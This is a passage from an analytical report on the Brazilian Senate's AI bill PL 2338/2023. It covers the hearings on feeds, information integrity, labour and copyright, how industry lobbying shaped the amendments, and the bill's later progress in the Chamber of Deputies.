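França told senators that feeds had stopped being chronological long ago, and that his own showed him football and travel because he likes them. According to Senado Federal's transcript of 1 July, he said he couldn't tell which risk Gomes had in mind, and that the clause regulated a technology and would affect freedom of expression. Luna complained that the clause put suggestions for films, songs and books in the same category as critical infrastructure and ignored their benefits. The wording was narrower than Luna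 suggested. A shop that recommends a book to make a sale may not be trying to maximise the time people spend, though a video service that wants people to keep watching probably is.

Oliveira defended automation with figures from YouTube. Users upload about 500 hours of video a minute, and machine learning had helped the company remove more than 20 million unsuitable videos in 2023. These figures are good evidence that YouTube needs such systems, but the high-risk label would not have banned them. The figures also give little information about how YouTube chooses which videos to promote.

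Romeu was worried about how search engines and social networks promote news. In Senado Federal's *18ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024), the transcript of 2 July, he said that these platforms bring news sites about two-thirds of their online audience worldwide. He argued that their recommendations often favour advertising revenue and engagement over quality, and that their owners can shape what people read to suit their own interests. Chatbots could make matters worse by using news reports while drawing readers away from the sites that paid for them. He cited a survey of more than 2,700 AI specialists, whose leading concerns included disinformation and the manipulation of public opinion. The survey measured what specialists expected, so it is weaker evidence of harm than the traffic figure is of news sites' dependence on these platforms.

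The newspaper publishers' association had no speaker at the 2024 hearings, so Romeu made the case for journalism. He had support from the government. Samara Castro, of the presidency's communications secretariat, said that people encounter AI most often through social networks and similar platforms, and that the law should limit those platforms' harmful side effects. She also wanted professional content producers to be paid in proportion to their contribution.

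### Information integrity and the charge of censorship

The draft listed information integrity among its principles and defined it as the reliability, precision and consistency of information. It also let regulators consider risks to information integrity, democracy and political pluralism when adding systems to the high-risk list. Castro said this followed guidance from the OECD and the United Nations.

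Opponents saw the bill as a way to control speech. In its December paper, Abes warned that the bill let executive-branch bodies regulate, inspect and punish internet services within very loose limits. It wanted to delete the clause on feeds and the article that let regulators extend the high-risk list. As a fallback, it proposed that only a specific law could add content recommendation to that list. Abes also asked to strike "information integrity" and "freedom of expression" from two other articles. Striking the second term was an odd request from an organisation defending free expression, but Abes presumably feared that any of these terms would give regulators a reason to intervene.

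Pontes thought the subject belonged in fake news legislation, but França had just reminded the hearing that the main bill on that, PL 2630, was still in the Chamber. Gomes said on 2 July that AI regulation should not be mixed up with elections or freedom of expression, which is hard to reconcile with the clause on feeds in his own text.

Romeu called the claim that the bill would restrict the flow of information "absolutely fallacious" and said it would help people get free, plural and reliable information. He was right that the provisions he quoted dealt with how systems work and did not order anyone to remove a post. But he did not address the risk that a platform that fears a fine may hide disputed posts without being ordered to, or that someone has to decide what counts as reliable. An independent regulator and a tighter definition would reduce that indirect risk. Deleting the clause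 on feeds would not address Romeu's complaint about the platforms' own power.

Some speakers also called the preliminary assessment "censorship," though it has little to do with speech. Paula Guedes of Coalizão Direitos na Rede replied that the assessment does not stop anyone from developing a system.

### What the unions asked for

On 2 July Carlos Coninck, the lawyer for the union federation CUT, called for urgent regulation and said the bill was ready for a vote. He worried about mass job losses and about algorithms making decisions over people at work. The draft already called for guidelines to limit job losses, encourage training and value collective bargaining.

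Coninck wanted the committee to accept in full Senator Fabiano Contarato's Amendment 53, which Gomes had accepted only in part. The amendment would make every body in the SIA responsible for rules to protect work, where the draft gave that task to a single council. It would also replace the vague language about "valuing" collective agreements with active support for union participation. Finally, it would make the state and the companies that develop or use AI share responsibility for retraining current workers and creating jobs, so that they did not replace people abruptly and in large numbers.

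He gave no estimate of how many jobs were at risk. The business evidence was equally weak. Souza said that in almost eight years he had not heard of a single dismissal caused by his company's technology. He recalled that a language graduate cried when he interviewed her in 2019 for a job improving chatbots, because she had found a place for herself in technology. But Ubots sells systems that handle companies' contact with customers, so any job losses would probably occur among its clients' staff, and Souza might never hear of them.

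Jefferson de Oliveira Gomes, the CNI's technology director, described a shortage of workers instead. He said Brazil's population is ageing and young people don't want to work on farms, so landowners in their seventies and eighties are turning to driverless tractors. Coninck's fears could still be justified, because using driverless tractors to fill farm vacancies doesn't protect the jobs of call centre workers or dubbing actors.

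Eduardo Gomes said the next day that he was "very worried" about labour relations, and mentioned countries that had combined shorter hours with higher pay. On 3 December, Data Privacy Brasil's *Nota pública sobre votação do projeto de lei de Inteligência Artificial* (2024) cited workers' constitutional right to protection against automation. The organisation supported the final committee text, but said it had set back that protection and workers' fundamental rights.

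## How did industry lobbying change the text?

Companies and their associations won most of what they wanted on social media feeds and much of what they wanted on paperwork, but the copyright chapter stayed in the bill. Gomes announced the main changes after the last hearing, in his drafts of 28 November and 3 December 2024. Senators' amendments link many of these changes to requests that business groups had made in public. Each amendment carries the name of the senator who filed it, but someone else may have written it.

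### Five disputed points, draft by draft

Pacheco's bill of May 2023 already let regulators reclassify risks as the technology changed. Gomes presented a preliminary rewrite on 24 April 2024 and took suggestions until 8 May, according to Senado Federal's *Ata da 15ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial* (2024), the minutes of that meeting. The table starts with his June draft, the version available to the July witnesses.

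| Point | June 2024 | 28 November | 3 December | 5 December, and as passed on 10 December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation systems | High-risk | High-risk | Off the high-risk list | Off the list, and only a specific law may regulate them where free expression is at stake |
| Regulators' power to add high-risk uses | Yes, including for risks to information integrity, democracy and pluralism | Yes, but large scale no longer a criterion | Yes, without the information and democracy criteria, and with a stronger duty to give reasons | As on 3 December |
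| Copyright | Developers disclose works used; owners may refuse or negotiate payment | Chapter kept | Chapter kept, with adjustments | As on 3 December |
| Information integrity | A principle, and a criterion for high risk | Both kept, with more weight on free expression | A principle; most other mentions gone | As on 3 December |
| Workers' protections | Guidelines on job losses, training and collective bargaining | Guidelines, with continuous training added | Guidelines; stronger wording rejected | As on 3 December |

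The last column covers two dates because the full Senate adjusted the wording of one article and otherwise passed the committee's text.

Gomes described the labour rules as minimum guarantees that only guide public policy. He rejected opposition leader Marcos Rogério's amendment on unions and collective agreements, and amendments by two senators from the governing Workers' Party (PT). One of them, Humberto Costa, told the committee he still wanted a right to human review when an algorithm hires or dismisses someone.

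### Less paperwork

*23ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (Senado Federal, 2024) records the speech in which Gomes explained the November draft to the committee. The draft made the preliminary assessment a voluntary good practice for companies. Costa-Ribeiro and Prado had both attacked the compulsory version at the hearings. Gomes credited the change to Senator Mara Gabrilli's Amendment 146, which also gave sector regulators a larger role.

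Gomes also removed the requirement that companies appoint an internal AI officer, as four amendments by three senators had asked. The text excluded research and pre-market testing, except for tests in real conditions. This exclusion addressed much of the complaint that Prado and the CNI's lawyer had made in September. A week later, Gomes said that he had also cut "excessive" demands from the impact assessment in response to ten amendments by six senators.

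The number of obligations in the bill, as counted by ITS, is a rough measure of the result. Scotti cited a count of 69 in July, and *Brazil's AI Law Faces Uncertain Future as Big Tech Warms to Trump* (Martins, 2025) gives the institute's count for the November version as 56. If ITS counted the same way both times, the bill had lost 13 obligations.

The CNI's formal proposals cannot have prompted Gabrilli's amendment, because she filed it on 4 November and the CNI's letter to the Senate is dated 11 November in Senado Federal's log of the bill. But industry had been making the same complaints in public since July, so she could already have known about them.

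### What Amendment 157 did

Between his reports of 3 and 5 December, Gomes added one amendment, no. 157 by Rogério, to those he accepted. The news site Núcleo reported a few days later that Gomes had accepted a Rogério amendment taking content recommendation off the high-risk list, but this was a different amendment from no. 157.

Amendment no. 157 (Rogério, 2024, *Emenda (ao PL 2338/2023)*) has a single article, which allows only a specific law to regulate the circulation of online content where this could affect free expression. That includes the use of AI to moderate or recommend content. Rogério argued that the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights requires any limit on expression to be set out in law, so regulators should not create such limits through their own rules. The amendment doesn't mention the high-risk list.

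Three other amendments dealt with the list: no. 153 by Rogério, no. 165 by Mecias de Jesus and no. 183 by Izalci Lucas. Gomes had already accepted all three, at least in part, on 3 December. Two days later, he told the committee that the old clause was too generic and could harm free expression. Senado Federal's *24ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024) records his explanation. According to the same document, no. 157 only inserted a new article, number 77.

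Núcleo's *How Conflicts Between the Executive and Big Techs Shaped Brazil’s AI Regulation* (2024) therefore described the effect of no. 153. Núcleo's earlier article, *In Brazil, Proposed AI Regulation Might Compromise Fight Against Child Abuse Material* (2024), quoted no. 157 and said that Gomes had rejected it. This claim was correct for the report of 3 December but out of date once he read the new report on the morning of 5 December.

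The final bill lets regulators add uses to the high-risk list after the law passes. Because of Article 77, however, Congress would probably have to pass another law before regulators could put recommendation systems back on that list.

### From a position paper to the bill

Abes published its position paper on 2 December, the same day Rogério, Jesus and Lucas filed these amendments. Its requests appear in the final text.

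Gomes deleted the clause on feeds, as Abes had asked. He kept the regulators' power to add to the high-risk list, but removed information integrity, free expression, the democratic process and political pluralism from the criteria for doing so. Article 77 is broader than the fallback Abes had proposed, because it also covers content moderation and is not limited to the high-risk list.

The match is close, but it does not prove that Abes wrote the amendments or persuaded the senators. França of Conselho Digital had objected to the same clause in July, and Rogério had his own political reasons. He told the committee that the language on information integrity would let someone decide what counts as reliable, which he compared to a "ministry of truth". A senator who feared government censorship could have filed the same amendments without hearing from any company.

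The government's allies also accepted the deal. Randolfe Rodrigues, the government's leader in Congress, said on 5 December that he wanted the full Senate to debate nos. 153 and 157 again. After the committee's agreement, he told Brasil de Fato, a left-wing news site, that Gomes had removed a "somewhat confusing" provision to build unity and that the principle of information integrity had survived. Rafael Zanatta of Data Privacy Brasil told Núcleo that the government's insistence on keeping that principle had prolonged the negotiations with companies. The government seems to have given up the clause on feeds partly to save the principle.

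According to Núcleo, a change on 3 December narrowed the bill's ban on AI used to produce child sexual abuse material. The earlier draft banned AI that could enable or facilitate its production, while the new one banned only systems designed for it. A general image generator that some users misuse would therefore escape the ban. Núcleo attributed the change to corporate lobbying, citing unnamed people who had taken part in the revision or watched it. It also noted that Gomes's report named no amendment as the cause, so the lobbying claim depends entirely on these sources. Ordinary drafting concerns could also explain the narrower wording, because a ban on everything that could be misused might cover most image generators.

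### What industry did not get

Núcleo reported that Gomes had rejected proposals from the CNI, the development ministry and the private sector. The ministry, however, said that the Senate had not fully accepted proposals the CNI had defended. The ministry's version is more accurate, because the CNI did get an exemption for testing. The ministry had met the CNI and other bodies to discuss the bill, and it shared industry's wish for more legal certainty. On 5 December, Gomes thanked the CNI for indicating "convergence" with the text.

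The CNI's clearest defeat was over the high-risk list, which it wanted to be exhaustive. Gomes rejected three amendments on how to classify systems and said the list should stay open. He argued that a closed list would soon be out of date and would give an unfair advantage to companies whose equally risky uses were not on it.

He turned down four amendments to limit the rules for general-purpose and generative models, and one on penalties. He refused to give employers' confederations seats in the SIA, because it coordinates public bodies and does not represent sectors of society. He also rejected further cuts to the preliminary and impact assessments, saying he had already relaxed both considerably.

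On copyright, Gomes accepted one amendment in full and seven in part, and rejected four. Rogério agreed with Abes that the copyright rules belonged in another bill, but disagreed with it about their substance. He told the committee that he fully supported protecting authors and that friends had approached him about the issue. He didn't press his own amendment.

The artists had lobbied too. On 5 December, with several artists in the room, Rodrigues read out names from a letter supporting the copyright rules, including Gilberto Gil, Caetano Veloso, Chico Buarque and the actor Fernanda Torres. Rodrigues led the government's side and Gomes belonged to the main opposition party, so the artists had support in both the government and the opposition. The technology companies had no comparable support for weakening the copyright chapter.

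Senators filed 198 amendments in the committee and withdrew four. Gomes accepted 84 of the remaining 194, in full or in part. The amendments came from all sides and some contradicted each other, so the acceptance rate doesn't measure industry's success.

### Did lobbying delay the vote?

The committee was due to vote on 9 July 2024 but postponed the decision. According to Brasil de Fato, an attempt to vote on Gomes's report failed because of lobbying by technology companies and the CNI, and resistance from the right and far right. In the days before the December vote, Brasil de Fato also named Google and Meta among the bill's opponents.

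On 9 July, Rogério filed motions to postpone the debate and the vote until 14 August. The committee never voted on them, and Viana declared them moot on 28 November. Even if they had passed, they would have accounted for only about five weeks of the almost five-month delay.

Another possible cause is that one of the committee's leaders was away. Opening the 28 November meeting, Viana greeted Gomes and mentioned "four, almost five months of leave and absence", which could refer to either man. The absent senator was probably Viana, the chairman, because Gomes replied by welcoming him back and had spoken in April of Viana's candidacy for mayor of Belo Horizonte. Brazil held its municipal elections in October.

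Gomes gave a different reason for the repeated extensions of the committee's mandate, saying that every sector of society had asked for more time. Business was certainly among them, so lobbying was one cause of the delay, but not the only one. Other groups also used the time, and the day after the CNI's letter in November, a group of authors' and performers' organisations wrote to the Senate to defend the copyright rules.

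### The votes

Viana kept the amendment period open until Monday 2 December, and senators filed 47 amendments that day. Gomes had a new report ready on the 3rd. The committee then postponed its meeting by two days.

On 5 December the committee approved the text by a symbolic vote, in which the chairman declares the result without counting individual votes. The meeting lasted 78 minutes. Pontes was absent on authorised leave, according to Senado Federal's *Ata da 24ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial* (2024).

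Senators filed another 45 amendments for the full Senate and withdrew 14. Gomes rejected the other 31. The parties withdrew all their requests for separate votes on particular amendments, including one from the PT, so amendments 153 and 157, on which Rodrigues had promised a debate, never came to a vote. The Senate passed the bill on 10 December. Senado Federal's log lists four senators who voted against it (Cleitinho, Eduardo Girão, Hamilton Mourão and Magno Malta) but doesn't include a tally of the votes in favour.

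There was no roll call, so there is no record of which senators would have voted to keep feeds on the high-risk list. That makes it harder to hold senators to account for particular clauses.

### How good is the evidence of lobbying?

The published papers and letters are the strongest evidence of what industry wanted, and the amendments show what happened to many of its requests. The evidence that those requests led to the amendments is weaker.

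People in the Senate told Núcleo it was "common knowledge" that technology companies were drafting amendments for senators. They had reason to know, but Núcleo did not name them or identify an amendment that a company had written, and it acknowledged that the practice was hard to map from public information. Its sources also called Rogério a spokesman for the big technology companies, but this opinion about his loyalties does not show who wrote his amendments.

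Martins reports that a delegation including Pontes met executives from Amazon, Google and Microsoft in Washington in March 2024, and that two senators from the trip later filed dozens of amendments to weaken the bill, some in identical wording. The identical wording is good evidence of a common author, though that author could be a trade association, a law firm or a party adviser. The timing is weaker evidence that the trip prompted the amendments. The log lists only three amendments between the trip and June, all by Senator Vanderlan Cardoso. Senators began filing them in large numbers on 11 June, four days after Gomes filed his first report, so the report is the more likely trigger.

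Companies also had a reason to stay in the background. Google and Meta had campaigned openly against the fake news bill, and a message on Google's Brazilian home page led to a police investigation, which the authorities later dropped. According to Martins, they changed tactics for the AI bill and left the arguments to sympathetic senators and to experts with links to organisations the companies fund.

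Visitor lists might have shown who met whom in the final days. Núcleo asked for the names of people other than members of Congress who attended Senate sessions from 3 to 5 December. The Senate's security department refused, saying that an internal directive treats visitors' names as personal data, although the Chamber of Deputies answers similar requests. Without the names, the public can't check whether lobbyists were there, but the refusal isn't evidence that they were.

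The Senate also received more than 2,000 pages of submissions on the bill, by Gomes's count. Lemos had criticised the late release of the consultation papers. These papers are better evidence than anonymous sources because anyone can compare their wording with the amendments.

Organised interests outside business also influenced the text. Data Privacy Brasil says it took part in drafting the jurists' version through Bioni. His role was official and public, whereas companies are alleged to have helped write amendments unofficially and out of public view.

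### The bill in the Chamber of Deputies

The Senate sent the bill to the Chamber on 17 March 2025, and a special committee began work on 20 May. Luísa Canziani chairs it and Aguinaldo Ribeiro is the rapporteur. The same business groups soon appeared on proposed guest lists for hearings. One request, which Capital Digital (2025) reproduced that May, listed the CNI, Conselho Digital, Abes, the competition institute Ibrac and a law professor, but no artists, unions or digital rights groups.

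The evidence on lobbying is better for this stage because the Chamber releases its access records. *How Big Tech Lobbying Shaped Brazilian Lawmakers’ Positions on AI Rules*, a 2026 investigation by Aos Fatos, used these records and found at least 83 visits to 15 members of the special committee between 20 May and October 2025. The visitors were lobbyists for Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The true number of contacts may be higher, since visitors can move freely once inside the building.

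Some lobbyists met legislators on the same day that those legislators spoke in the industry's favour. The deputy Vitor Lippi met OpenAI's head of policy for Latin America on 2 September 2025 and called for lighter rules at a hearing that day. Lippi's office said that the meeting was at 5.30 pm, after the hearing, and that he had held these views for years. If so, the meeting cannot have prompted the speech, though it shows that OpenAI had access to a deputy who agreed with it.

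Aos Fatos found its clearest example of influence in a different bill, on protecting children online. That bill's rapporteur, Jadyel Alencar, accepted suggestions from Google and Meta and removed or altered duties on platforms, and those changes became law. SOMO's *Brazil* cites a count of 1,850 lobbying meetings by big technology companies between 2019 and 2025, but says much of this lobbying targeted the child protection and fake news bills.

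The Chamber of Deputies can still change anything the Senate settled, but an amended bill would return to the Senate. IBM has asked deputies to loosen the risk classification. At the Chamber's hearing of 2 September, Maranhão, one of the jurists, questioned whether training infringes copyright at all. Lippi has suggested that the copyright law could cover the issue instead.

Deputies expected to vote at the end of 2025, but Ribeiro's report did not appear because the bill lacked political momentum. Canziani later said the committee should consider it in the first half of 2026. An undated presentation on the Senate's website describes the bill as "parked" in the special committee. Meanwhile, newspapers have begun to settle the copyright question themselves. According to the same presentation, *Folha de S.Paulo* negotiated an end to a lawsuit against OpenAI and *O Estado de S. Paulo* chose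 licensing, which leaves a risk that only the large publishers will be paid.
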